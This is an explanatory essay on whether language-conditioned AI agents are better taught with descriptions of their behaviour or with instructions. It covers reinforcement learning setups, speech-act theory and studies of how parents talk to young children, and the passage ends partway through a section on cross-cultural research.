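# Descriptions and instructions as ways of teaching agents with language, and what parents' speech to children suggests

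## How agents are taught with language, and the claim about parents

A language-conditioned agent is a program or robot whose actions depend on a sentence as well as on what it observes. Examples include a household robot that responds to "clean up the kitchen" and a program that operates a desktop computer when someone types a request. People can teach such an agent with instructions or with behaviour descriptions. An instruction asks the agent to make something true, and usually comes before the agent acts. A behaviour description tells the agent what it is doing or has just done. Most research on these agents has used instructions. In 2020, researchers who model child development objected that parents seldom teach this way, and built an agent that learned from descriptions. Their objection raises the factual question of how parents talk, and the harder question of why a machine should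 learn as a child does.

### Policy, trajectory, reward and goal

Suppose an agent is in a room with an unlocked red door and a blue key. At each moment it observes the room and chooses an action, such as turning, stepping forward, or picking up or opening an object. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did during one attempt, for example that it turned left, walked three steps and picked up the blue key.

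A reward is a number that scores an outcome, such as 1 when the red door opens and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error to collect more reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formulation. The policy π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and learning aims to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward after one more action and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, opening the door on the fourth action is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and opening it on the tenth is worth about 0.39, so learning favours the quicker route.

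An agent that only ever has to open the red door can learn to do so without language. Language becomes useful when the same agent must sometimes open the door and sometimes fetch the key, because the room looks the same in both cases. The policy then takes the goal g as a further input and becomes π(a | s, g).

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a compact representation of what to aim for, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For "open the red door", the representation is the sentence turned into a list of numbers, and the function returns 1 whenever the red door is open. When a person gives an instruction, they supply only the words, and the function has to come from somewhere else. A description such as "You picked up the blue key", said just after the agent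 does so, supplies the words together with one example of a situation that satisfies them.

### Command, attempt, reward

The usual way to train an agent uses an instruction, an environment and a verifier, which is a program that determines whether the agent achieved the objective. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, defines a task as these three parts. In each training cycle, the environment starts from a fixed state, the agent receives the instruction and acts until it stops or runs out of steps, and the verifier returns a score. A learning algorithm then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

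*Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) describes a current version of that last step. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a score between 0 and 1 for the state in which it leaves the computer. The algorithm subtracts the mean score of all the attempts from each score and divides by their standard deviation. It applies the result, called the advantage, to everything the model generated during that attempt.

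Suppose the agent in the room tries eight times to open the red door and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, even from the attempt in which the agent walked straight to the blue key and picked it up. A person watching would have had something to say about that attempt, but the recipe has no way to use such comments.

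Imitation learning also uses instructions phrased as commands, but no reward. A person or program demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the demonstrated actions when given the same instruction and observations.

### How instructions became the standard

The early landmark is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at the end of the 1960s. It held typed conversations about a simulated table of toy blocks. Winograd (1971) explains in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that it executed commands, answered questions and accepted information. In one exchange, the user told it that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then had it build one. So users gave agents statements as well as commands from the start, but SHRDLU did not learn to act from either, because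 Winograd had built in its knowledge of the blocks and how to move them.

By 2006 researchers were working on route instructions, such as directions through an unfamiliar building. In 2011 Tellex, Kollar and colleagues, in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, trained a robotic forklift system to carry out requests such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck." To collect the sentences, they showed 45 people videos of a simulated forklift at work, 22 videos in all, and asked each person to type a command that would make an expert operator do what the video showed. Because people wrote the commands to match behaviour they had already seen, the system in effect learned from descriptions phrased as orders.

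These early systems mostly translated a sentence into a formal structure before acting on it. Luketina and colleagues recount that, with deep learning, it became common to feed the sentence and the observation into one neural network, which learned to connect them during training. Such networks need a great many examples, which simulated worlds could provide.

BabyAI (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known example, and the room with the door and the key could be one of its levels. It is a flat grid of rooms containing coloured doors, keys, balls and boxes. At every step the agent sees the seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it and receives an instruction in a small artificial subset of English. The grammar allows about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ instructions and fixes what each one means, so a verifier can check automatically whether the agent has carried it out. This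 is probably a large part of why commands took over, because a researcher who can generate millions of commands and their tests at almost no cost has little reason to hire people to watch the agent and comment.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues eventually wanted a person in the loop, and they hoped to exchange ideas with researchers who study how children acquire language. But they reported that the methods of the day needed millions of reward checks or hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, far more than a human teacher would provide.

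Much larger models still use the same recipe. Robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a sentence and output movements. Google DeepMind's newest is Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced in November 2026 as the company's most capable (Parada, 2026). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the main task of such models is to carry out instructions in the real world.

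Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, add to the language instruction that a human annotator conventionally gives each training example. People review recorded attempts, mark the stretches where the robot made a mistake, and grade the overall quality from 1 to 5. These labels let the team train on failed attempts as well as good ones. When the robot is later put to use, the prompt specifies high quality and no mistakes, so labels that described past attempts now serve as instructions, as with the forklift.

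For agents that operate computers, the three ingredients can now be generated in bulk. *CUA-Gym* (2026) presents a pipeline in which one AI agent constructs a task's starting state and correctly finished state while a second writes the reward function, and the two iterate until the function can distinguish the states. The Qwen team built about 40,000 verifiable tasks. The resulting agent scores 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, up from 73.3 for the team's previous model. Instructions with automatic checks plainly work, and any case for descriptions has to acknowledge that.

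### Language a task requires and language that merely helps

Luketina and colleagues sorted this research differently, by whether the agent could succeed without the language. In a language-conditional task, the agent needs the language because the words are part of the problem. If it is rewarded for following whichever instruction it has just heard, "open the red door" or "fetch the blue key", an agent that ignores the sentence can only guess. In a language-assisted task, the agent could succeed without the words but may learn faster with them. Their example comes from a video game in which the player collects keys and dodges skulls. A note that a key opens a door of its own colour sets no goal, but it would save the agent from trying the blue key on a locked red door. The two categories can overlap, since an agent may need one sentence to know its goal and benefit from another about how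 the world works. Researchers still use the scheme, as *Select-to-Act* (2026) does to organise earlier work.

The survey found more studies of language-conditional tasks than of language-assisted ones, and only a few that used unstructured, descriptive text. Luketina and colleagues called for more research using such text because it is abundant in manuals, wikis and books.

In the survey, "descriptive text" means text about the world, such as "Scorpions are fast", not text about what the agent has just done. The survey is good evidence that instructions dominated the field in 2019, but it doesn't show whether telling an agent about its own behaviour would teach it anything.

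### The claim about parents

Seven researchers, among them Cédric Colas and Tristan Karch, raised the objection in 2020. Colas, Karch and two of their co-authors, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Clément Moulin-Frier, worked in Bordeaux on the Flowers team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The team's background is in developmental robotics, a field whose researchers use ideas from psychology and neuroscience to model how minds develop, and often test their models on robots.

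In their survey of that field, Colas and colleagues object that most reinforcement learning approaches train agents on predefined tasks with learning signals that engineers define by hand, whereas children spend much of their time exploring for its own sake. They prefer "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals and judge for themselves whether they have reached them.

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced an agent called IMAGINE. A simulated caregiver watches IMAGINE play and describes what it achieved at the end of each episode. The paper justifies this design with the claim that descriptions are "a key component of how parents 'teach' language to infants", while instruction following is "rarely seen in real parent-child interactions".

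The claim about parents is narrow because Colas and colleagues define instruction following as a linguistic command followed by a reward. A father who tells his daughter to put her shoes on, and says nothing more once she has, gives a command but no reward. Parents could often give commands like this and the claim would still be true. It would support teaching by description much better if it meant that parents rarely tell children what to do at all. The claim is also about how infants learn language, while a robot's owner mostly wants the robot to learn to do things.

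A year later, an overlapping group gave a more mixed account. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) started from Alan Turing's suggestion that one might teach a machine by "the normal teaching of a child". They write that parents first narrate a child's activities, which fits the claim that parents describe. But in the same list, parents also steer the child by directing its attention and breaking tasks into parts. The tutor also steers in the paper's account of tutoring, which draws on research with children assembling blocks, by keeping the child on the instructed goal and away from the child's own goals.

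Colas and colleagues also give a reason for using descriptions that doesn't depend on how parents speak to children. They argue that people find it easier to give feedback after the agent has acted, especially when nobody knows in advance what the agent can make happen, so nobody can list commands for it. For example, someone who can't predict what the agent will do with the blue key can still report that it has just wedged the door open with it.

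The argument from parents takes up only a sentence or two of the IMAGINE paper, and its authors never set it out in steps. Reconstructed, it needs four premises:

1. Parents mostly describe what their children are doing, and rarely instruct them.
2. Describing helps children learn.
3. Artificial agents can learn from descriptions.
4. What works for children carries over to artificial agents.

These premises are supposed to imply that people should teach agents by describing what the agents do. The premises differ in kind. How parents talk can be measured by counting utterances, though the count depends on what one considers an instruction. Whether the talk helps children is a causal question, since a habit can be common among parents without helping the child. Engineers can find out whether agents learn from descriptions by building some, and a success would stand even if the claims about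 parents turned out to be false. The step from children to machines is the least secure, because a toddler has abilities and interests that a newly initialised network lacks.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that descriptions are a good way to teach an agent. Descriptions may still be worse than 40,000 commands with automatic checks. To justify preferring descriptions, a teacher needs a direct comparison, or at least an account of when each kind of sentence helps the learner more. The rest of the text first settles what counts as a description, since the forklift commands showed how easily one can be mistaken for an instruction. It then tests each premise and makes the comparison.

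## What separates a description from an instruction

The people who wrote the forklift commands were describing videos, although every sentence they typed was an order, so wording alone can't separate descriptions from instructions. Philosophers distinguish the two by asking what has gone wrong when the words and the world don't match.

### Where the mistake lies

The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book on intention, and Searle retells it in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he takes. At the exit the two men hold identical lists. Suppose both lists have "bacon" on them, but the man took pork chops. The detective can correct his mistake by changing "bacon" to "pork chops" on his list. The shopper can't correct his mistake that way, because he took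 the wrong item.

Searle says that descriptions and instructions differ in their direction of fit. Descriptions and reports have a word-to-world direction, meaning the speaker is supposed to make the words match the world. Requests and commands have a world-to-word direction, because the hearer is supposed to make the world match the words. *Against representations with two directions of fit* points out that Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit". Searle derives the direction from the purpose of the utterance. An order is an attempt to get the hearer to do something, while a description represents how something is. Suggesting and insisting differ in strength but can have the same purpose, so "instruction" can cover a gentle hint as well as an order.

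Suppose the agent in the room with the red door picks up a ball, and a person says "You picked up the blue key." The description is false, and the person can correct it by changing the last two words. If the person had instead said "Pick up the blue key" beforehand, the agent would have failed to follow the instruction, and changing the words afterwards would not alter that.

Three-year-olds already treat a false description differently from a disobeyed command. Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009), in *Done wrong or said wrong?*, showed children two hand puppets, one that acted and one that spoke. In some trials the speaker misdescribed the action, saying, for instance, that the cow was cooking a carrot when it was cooking an egg. In others the speaker gave a command, such as to feed the pig, and the actor fed a monkey instead. After a false description, three-year-olds protested against the speaker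 in 47% of trials and against the actor in 15%. After a disobeyed command, they protested against the actor in 60% and against the speaker in 3%.

### What the speaker proposes

Direction of fit determines whether an utterance has succeeded, but not what the hearer should do on hearing it. Linguists answer this by building on Robert Stalnaker's idea of the common ground, the information that people in a conversation treat as accepted. According to Roberts (2018), in *Speech Acts in Discourse Context*, a speaker who asserts something proposes to add it to the common ground, one who gives a direction proposes that the hearer adopt an intention to act, and one who asks a question proposes that they find out the answer together. Paul Portner describes a request as adding an item to the hearer's to-do list, and Yang (2022), in *Are You Asking Me or Telling Me?*, uses that idea alongside the common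 ground.

Descriptions and instructions are both proposals, so the hearer can reject either, but not in the same way. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, gives the example of someone who asks how to get to Harlem and is told "Take the A-train." A bystander can object with "No, take the M4 bus" but not with "That's false!", because an instruction is neither true nor false.

An artificial agent has to handle instructions and descriptions differently. An instruction fills the goal input g in the policy π(a | s, g), and the agent acts on it without checking whether it is true. A behaviour description is paired with a trajectory and states what happens in it. If the description is false, the agent gets a wrong example of what the words mean.

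### Four properties of an utterance

Much of the confusion about descriptions and instructions comes from running together four properties: clause type, speech act, timing and subject matter.

Clause type is grammatical form. *Clause types and speech acts in speech to children*, by Zaitsu, Wehbe and colleagues, defines three types in English: a declarative has a subject and a verb that agrees with it, an interrogative puts an auxiliary verb before the subject or opens with a word such as "what", and an imperative has neither a subject nor tense.

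The speech act is what the speaker does with the sentence. Speakers usually use declaratives to assert, interrogatives to ask and imperatives to request, but Roberts argues that imperative form is neither necessary nor sufficient for a direction. If someone asks what the landlady wants, a flatmate can reply "Pay your rent by Monday", which reports the landlady's demand without making one.

Speech acts are harder to identify than clause types because they depend on the speaker's purpose. Yang notes that someone could say "The campus is closed tomorrow" to inform, warn or lament, and that annotators rarely agree when choosing from a long list of speech acts. They agree much more often when the categories are broad. Zaitsu and colleagues sorted parents' utterances into assertions, questions, requests and exclamations, using recordings so they could hear the intonation and see the child's reaction.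 Two annotators both coded a tenth of the corpus, and their agreement on speech acts was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Instructions usually come before the act and behaviour descriptions during or after it, but timing alone doesn't define either. Searle notes that a report can be about the past or present while a prediction must be about the future, but in both the speaker tries to match words to the world.

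A sentence's subject matter is what it is about, which may be the learner's behaviour or what is good or bad in the world.

| Utterance | Clause type | Speech act | Usual timing | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the blue key." | imperative | request | before | behaviour |
| "You need to pick up the blue key." | declarative | request | before | behaviour |
| "Could you pick up the blue key?" | interrogative | request | before | behaviour |
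| "You're picking up the blue key." | declarative | assertion | during | behaviour |
| "You picked up the blue key." | declarative | assertion | after | behaviour |
| "Blue keys are valuable." | declarative | assertion | any time | what is good or bad |

### Two meanings of "description"

When Colas and colleagues write that parents describe, they mean sentences like "You picked up the blue key." Other researchers use the same word for sentences like "Blue keys are valuable."

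*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) belongs to the second group. Its learner chooses among mushrooms with features such as green, blue, spotted or striped. The reward for a mushroom is the sum of the values of its features, R(a, w) = w·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the features that mushroom a has and w lists what each is worth. Only the speaker knows w. An instruction names one mushroom to pick. A description gives the value of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2. The learner then discards every hypothesis about w in which blue has some other value.

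Suppose a patch holds a spotted red, a striped green and a striped blue mushroom. A learner that takes words literally will pick the spotted red one if told to. In a later patch without a spotted red mushroom, it chooses at random, because the instruction covers only cases where that mushroom is available. Sumers and colleagues therefore call an instruction a partial policy. A learner that hears "blue is worth −2" instead expects −2 from the blue mushroom and 0 from each of the other two, if it considers good and bad values equally likely for every other feature. It can't yet choose between the red and the green mushroom, but it can avoid blue mushrooms in every patch it visits.

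"You picked the blue mushroom" would give this learner no such help, because the learner couldn't tell from it whether picking blue was wise. Sumers and colleagues make the same distinction, separating their work from research on language that describes an agent's behaviour. Researchers have typically used such language to structure how the agent represents its task or to guide its exploration.

Behaviour descriptions narrate an agent's movements, while reward descriptions state which features of the world are good or bad, without naming an action. Both have the word-to-world direction of fit, but they need separate names because evidence that one kind teaches an agent well isn't evidence that the other does. Facts about how the world works, such as "Scorpions are fast", belong in neither group.

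### Hard cases

Zaitsu and colleagues give "You have to go forwards" as an example of a declarative used to make a request. The same words could state a rule, as when a parent explains how pawns move in chess. One can tell the two uses apart by what counts as a mistake. If the child goes backwards and the parent objects to the movement, the sentence was an instruction. If an older sibling objects that the piece can go backwards, and the parent takes the sentence back, it was an assertion about the game.

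Modal verbs such as "have to" and "can" are a useful clue, since 58% of declarative requests in the recordings contained one, against 18% of declarative assertions. Requests without a modal are easier to mistake for descriptions. "You line them up" is a request, while "You lined them up" describes what the child did, and a program that reads transcripts can distinguish them only by the tense of the verb. Small changes of wording also matter in IMAGINE, which turns descriptions into goals by deleting the word "you".

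When a parent says "Can you move your foot please?" to a child, the sentence has the form of a question but is an instruction. The parent wants the foot to move and won't be satisfied if the child answers "yes" and stays put. A doctor who says "Can you move your foot?" after an accident may want to know whether the patient can, and "no" would be an acceptable answer.

A parent might say "Press the button" when the infant is already pressing it. In Roberts's terms, the parent proposes an intention that the infant already has, so the proposal changes little. Zaitsu and colleagues faced a similar case when a parent exclaimed "look at all those babies!" while the child was holding up the dolls. They coded it as an exclamation because the parent wasn't directing the child to do anything. "Press the button" is still an instruction if the parent wants the infant to keep pressing, because letting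 go would then be a failure to comply. But the infant hears "press" and "button" during the act, just as with a description of the behaviour, so the timing may matter more than the speech act for learning what the words mean.

A parent says "You're putting the cup away" before the child has moved. If this is a prediction and the child leaves the cup on the table, the parent was wrong. More often, the parent would think the child had disobeyed, which makes the sentence an instruction.

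To avoid this ambiguity when comparing predictions with commands, Lohse, Gräfenhain and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children Understand the Normative Implications of Future-Directed Speech Acts*, had their puppet begin its predictions with "I think", because people often use sentences like "You will clean up your room" as orders. In their first experiment, 16 four-year-olds mostly blamed the actor when it ignored a command. When a prediction failed, they blamed speaker and actor about equally, and many of their protests were ambiguous. The children did blame the speaker more often after failed predictions than after ignored commands, and Lohse and colleagues conclude from the study as a whole that children understand the difference from age four. Descriptions of the future may still be harder to recognise than descriptions of the present, perhaps because the events they describe haven't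 happened yet.

The last case comes from training machines. An agent is told "Open the red door" but picks up the blue key instead. A teacher watches the attempt and supplies "Pick up the blue key", the command that the agent would have been obeying. This is a hindsight instruction, and researchers have studied mathematically how agents can learn from such sentences. Although the sentence is an imperative, the teacher isn't trying to get anyone to pick up the key. If the agent had in fact picked up a ball, the mistake would be the teacher's, to be fixed by editing the sentence. By the test of the two lists, a hindsight instruction is therefore a behaviour description.

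When a description is used as training data, the policy learns to produce the recorded behaviour in response to those words. The next person who types them is then giving an instruction.

### Praise, correction and demonstration

A parent who says "good boy" after a child puts a cup away evaluates the act without describing it. This praise is more like a reward than a description, because the child has to work out what earned it. It also differs from a reward description, such as "A tidy table is nice", which names the feature that matters. Parents can combine praise with description, as in "You put the cup away, well done." The first half of that sentence would be true even if the parent had wanted the cup left out.

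A correction compares what happened with what should have happened. "No, that's not the pig" makes sense only if the child was supposed to feed the pig. A correction may contain a behaviour description, such as "you're feeding the monkey", or lead to a new instruction. But a behaviour description doesn't depend on what the child was supposed to do, and it can be accurate whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

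In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task and the learner sees which actions to take, possibly without hearing a word. A behaviour description instead describes the learner's own trajectory in words. A mother who says "I'm turning the key" as she unlocks the door is describing her own behaviour, so her child would have to map her movements onto their own before they could use her words as they would a description of their own actions.

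### Sentences that describe and direct at once

According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, some signals both describe and direct. Her first example in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995), named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, is a hen that calls her chicks to food. The call is descriptive because it works properly only if there is food where she is calling, and directive because its function is to bring the chicks over to eat. The chicks act on the call directly, without first forming a belief about the food and combining it with a desire to eat to reach a conclusion. Millikan argues that such signals are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure commands, which are useful only to a creature that can combine facts with goals.

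She finds the same thing in how adults talk to children. "We don't eat peas with our fingers" describes what people do and prescribes what the child should do. She thinks both functions are part of the sentence's conventional use, so the child doesn't have to infer the prescription. Orders such as "You will not leave the house today, Johnny, until your room is clean" work similarly. They pass an intention directly to the child, who both acts on it and expects it to happen. The cup sentence could easily be of this kind. If much of parents' talk both describes and instructs, then asking which of the two they are doing is a false choice.

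*Against representations with two directions of fit* argues that no representation can have both directions of fit towards the same content. Suppose a shopping list had both directions and included bananas, while the basket held none. The rule for descriptions would require deleting "bananas" from the list, and the rule for orders would require putting bananas in the basket. After both changes the list and the basket would still disagree, and repeating the corrections would never make them match. The paper is arguing against Searle's later claim that the declarations behind institutions such as money and presidencies have both directions of fit, but it takes no stand on whether such declarations create the institutions. It accepts that philosophers widely allow a representation to have opposite directions of fit towards different contents. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the hen's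 call, which describes where the food is and directs where the chicks should go. It probably doesn't rule out the peas example either, since the description is about people in general and the prescription is for one child.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that the theory of meaning behind Millikan's proposal would make every representation both descriptive and directive, so the label "pushmi-pullyu" would no longer pick out a special class of primitive signals. Henry Schiller, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, similarly argues that any speech act that counts as an assertion also counts as a directive, because the speaker is trying to get others to act as though something were true. Even if he is right, directing an agent to accept that it has picked up the blue key is different from directing it to pick up the key, because only the second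 gives the agent a new task.

A learner can also use timing and the speaker's reaction to tell a description from an instruction. If a parent says "You put the cup away" when the cup is already in the cupboard, the child has nothing left to do with that cup, which suggests a description. If the sentence doesn't match what the child does, a parent who was describing will revise it, perhaps to "Oh, you're keeping it", while a parent who was instructing will repeat the request or steer the child towards the cupboard. For artificial agents, engineers can make the distinction clear by fixing when each kind of sentence arrives. IMAGINE receives its descriptions once there is a trajectory for them to match, whereas a BabyAI agent has its instruction from the start.

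It is less clear how well the youngest children use these cues. In Rakoczy and Tomasello's experiment, two-year-olds protested against the actor in 25% of the trials with disobeyed commands and never against the speaker. After false descriptions, they protested about equally often against the speaker (13% of trials) and the actor (10%). They rarely protested at all, so they may have been reluctant to object. An experimenter also helped the three-year-olds by telling them beforehand whether the speaking puppet would describe the action or give an order.

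Yang's simulations suggest, however, that a child could learn a good deal from an imperfect sense of what a parent is doing. Simulated learners that sorted English sentences into clause types failed to find the right categories from grammatical form alone, and information about speech acts improved the sorting even when 70% of it was noise. Researchers who count parents' descriptions and instructions have a stricter task, because they have to assign "We don't eat peas with our fingers" to a category, and their totals will depend on which one they choose.

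## How often parents describe, ask and instruct

Colas and colleagues claim that parents teach language by describing and rarely by giving a command and then a reward. They cite Michael Tomasello's book *Constructing a Language* and a 1992 article on how mothers respond to babies.

*Maternal Responsiveness to Infants in Three Societies* (Bornstein, 1991), an earlier version of the article, compared 72 first-time mothers of five-month-olds, 24 each in New York, Paris and Tokyo. Researchers filmed each pair at home for 45 minutes. They noted when the baby looked at a person, looked at its surroundings, made a contented sound or cried, and classed the mother's response as social, environmental, nurturing, imitative or other. In all three cities, mothers matched their responses to what the baby was doing. They encouraged the baby's interest in its surroundings when it was exploring, imitated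 its sounds and comforted it when it was upset.

These categories don't separate describing from instructing. "That's a ball" and "Look at the ball" could both be environmental responses, and a mother can comfort a baby without saying anything. The researchers also counted only the mother's first response after the baby did something, so they would have missed any instruction that prompted the baby to act. The study shows that mothers are responsive, which is consistent with them describing a lot, but it can't show that they rarely instruct. Even if the researchers had found few commands, we could conclude little about speech to toddlers, because five-month-olds can follow hardly any commands.

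*Constructing a Language*, which the IMAGINE paper cites without a page number, presents Tomasello's general theory of how children learn to talk. In his usage-based view, children build their grammar from phrases they hear repeatedly. The theory requires parents to repeat themselves, but not to describe more than they command. Tomasello also helped count what mothers say, and the results fit the claim poorly.

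### The forms of mothers' sentences

Researchers were already classifying mothers' sentences in the 1970s. In *Mother, I'd rather do it myself*, Newport, Gleitman and Gleitman (1977) classified mothers' speech and the ways mothers adjust it as a child's language develops. They then asked how far this speech influences learning, and the paper's subtitle refers to "some effects and non-effects".

In *A construction based analysis of child directed speech*, Cameron-Faulkner, Lieven and Tomasello (2003) sorted the speech of twelve English-speaking mothers by grammatical form. Only about 15% of the mothers' utterances had a subject, a verb and an object in that order, as in "You picked up the key". Most were questions, imperatives, fragments or copulas (sentences built on the verb "to be", such as "That's a dog"). The mothers also repeated themselves as much as Tomasello's theory requires, beginning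 just over half of their utterances with one of 52 phrases, such as "Are you", "It's" and "Let's".

Some descriptions of behaviour have no object, such as "You're jumping". Cameron-Faulkner and Hickey (2011), in *Form and function in Irish child directed speech*, give a broader figure for the same mothers. About a quarter of their roughly 17,000 utterances had a full subject and predicate with an ordinary verb. Full-sentence descriptions of what the child was doing therefore made up at most a quarter of the mothers' speech, and that quarter also includes sentences about themselves, other people and the toys. Fragments such as "Putting it away" could also describe what the child was doing, but nobody counted how many did.

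Another drawback of counting forms is that a category can mix form with purpose. Cameron-Faulkner and Hickey dropped the category "imperative" when they turned to Irish because they objected that the term describes both. They studied one mother on the west coast of Ireland, who filmed herself and her 21-month-old son during daily life, without a researcher in the room. They coded the purpose of her 1,601 utterances separately from the form. Most of her recurrent sentence patterns had a single purpose, so form is a reasonable but imperfect guide to purpose. For example, she completed the pattern "The … is nice" with a snail, a small house, a teddy and a train. All four sentences are assertions, and none is about what her son was doing.

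### Five families at play

Zaitsu and colleagues coded purpose on a larger scale, using 15,243 utterances from recordings of five parents playing with their children in Providence, Rhode Island. Each parent contributed about 1,000 utterances at each of three ages of the child (one, two and three). Annotators marked the clause type of each utterance and judged its purpose from the video, and they agreed closely on the sample that both coded.

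The annotators classified 9,835 utterances as assertions, questions or requests. The shares changed with the child's age:

| Child's age | Assertions | Questions | Requests | Utterances classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 36% | 23% | 3,072 |
| Two | 51% | 29% | 21% | 3,425 |
| Three | 53% | 26% | 21% | 3,338 |

Requests barely changed, while assertions became more common and questions less common. Nearly all of the fall in questions was in those with words such as "what" and "where", which dropped from 21% of classified utterances at age one to 12% at age three. Parents therefore asked these questions most when their children were least able to answer. Perhaps they asked many of them, like "What's that?", mainly to draw the child's attention to something.

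Counting only imperatives would have missed some of the instructions. Imperatives made up 17% of full clauses, but more than a quarter of the requests took another form, such as "Why don't you use the other bat?" or "You take it with you."

The percentages also depend on whether one counts the roughly 5,400 utterances that received none of the three labels, nearly all of which were fragments without a verb phrase, such as "good boy". When these are included, assertions make up 31% of everything the parents said and requests 14%. The figure for requests is probably too low, since a parent who says "Gently!" or "Shoes!" may well be giving an instruction, and most fragments of that sort were not coded as any speech act.

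Even if only 14% of a parent's utterances are instructions, the child hears them often. According to *Crosslinguistic language development*, a set of lecture slides, the twelve mothers whom Cameron-Faulkner and colleagues studied averaged about 1,400 utterances over four half-hour recordings. If a parent talks at that pace and 14% of the utterances are requests, the child hears nearly 100 requests an hour, or about one every 37 seconds.

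Yang found the same ranking of clause types at a younger age. In 7,039 utterances from parents to children of up to 18 months, declaratives were the most frequent type, followed by interrogatives and then imperatives. This is weak confirmation, because Yang used the same collection of recordings and also studied five children. Much of parents' speech to the youngest children isn't in sentences. Before analysing the grammar, Yang excluded utterances that consisted only of a noun or an interjection, such as "Elmo!" or "Oh", which made up 44% of the total. A parent who says "Elmo!" is naming something, which is neither describing the child's behaviour nor telling the child what to do.

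### How many assertions are about the child's behaviour

In the table, parents make assertions about twice as often as they give instructions, but an assertion can be about anything, so not all of them are descriptions of what the child is doing. Zaitsu and colleagues' examples include "That's the photograph book we made" and "Saw a lot of them earlier." IMAGINE's simulated caregiver would produce neither, because it comments only on what the agent has just achieved. Zaitsu and colleagues had no reason to separate assertions about the child's current behaviour from the rest, since they wanted to know how children learn to link clause types with speech acts.

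In their figures, parents of one-year-olds made 1,255 assertions and 701 requests, so behaviour descriptions would outnumber requests only if at least 56% of the assertions were about what the child was doing or had just done. At age three, with 1,770 assertions and 694 requests, 40% would be enough. Both percentages seem high for parents who also name objects, explain how toys work, talk about absent relatives and say what they themselves are doing. The higher threshold applies to the younger children, who are closer to the infants that Colas and colleagues had in mind.

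Some questions, though, contain nearly everything a description would. "You kissing that baby too?" describes what the child is doing and differs from a description mainly in its rising intonation. About 7% of the classified utterances were questions phrased as statements or missing their opening words. This group also includes "You want your ball?" and "Wanna go on your swing?", so only some of the questions were about what the child was doing. Counting those as behaviour descriptions would lower the thresholds a little, and might be right for word learning, since the child hears "kissing" while kissing the doll. Other researchers have separately measured how often parents use a verb before, during or after the action it names.

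### Play, meals and getting dressed

The parents in Providence were playing with their children, with no task to finish. According to the slides, most studies of speech to children have used a similar setting, with a mother and child playing indoors and nobody else present. But parents and children also eat, wash, dress and leave the house together. A father trying to get his daughter's arms into her coat has more reason to say "Hold still" than one watching her stack blocks. If instructions are more common in such routines, studies of play underestimate how often parents instruct their children.

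How often parents describe, ask and instruct probably depends on the activity. Cameron-Faulkner and Hickey cite the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who observed that mealtimes, nappy changes and simple games each come with their own predictable ways of talking. Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues, in *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences*, refer to day-long recordings of Canadian children in which the amount of speech varied with the activity and the number of adults present. But a parent could say very little at lunch and still describe and instruct in the same proportions as during play, so a difference in the amount of speech doesn't establish a difference in those proportions.

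In *A comparative study of child-directed language across five cultures*, Kidd, Hellwig and colleagues (2025) quote a mother who speaks Pitjantjatjara, an Aboriginal language of central Australia. When her son Andrew was 21 months old, he and his older brother were near a branch that she thought might hurt him. She told the brother to bring Andrew away and, after five more attempts to get him to act, told Andrew "Move!" and then "Get up and move!" In a recording made seven months later, she told Andrew that "Mummy is making pretty colours", then repeated it with the words in a different order. The same mother both instructs and describes, although here she describes her own activity rather than her son's.

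Another of their examples comes from Papua New Guinea, where a Qaqet-speaking mother was preparing food while her children, aged two and three, helped to clean the vegetables. She told the younger one "you put (it) here" and "you break (it)", and told the older one to put his piece on the plate. Kidd and colleagues present these sentences as typical of what she said to the two children. She was asking them to break off the usable parts and put them in a dish, but in English translation her sentences look like behaviour descriptions, and anyone who sorted the translated transcript by clause type would count them as such.

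A few exchanges can't show how often parents describe, ask or instruct. To measure how the activity affects these frequencies, researchers would have to count descriptions and instructions in the same families during play, meals and dressing. The published totals come from play or from a mixture of activities, so they don't measure this effect.

### Communities where parents talk differently

The five languages Kidd and colleagues compared are Qaqet, Pitjantjatjara and Murrinhpatha (both Australian), Tagalog in the Philippines and Inuktitut in northern Canada. They looked for features reported in speech to children elsewhere, such as high pitch and a special baby vocabulary. Several were missing from at least one of the languages, but all five had frequent questions, directives and prompts.

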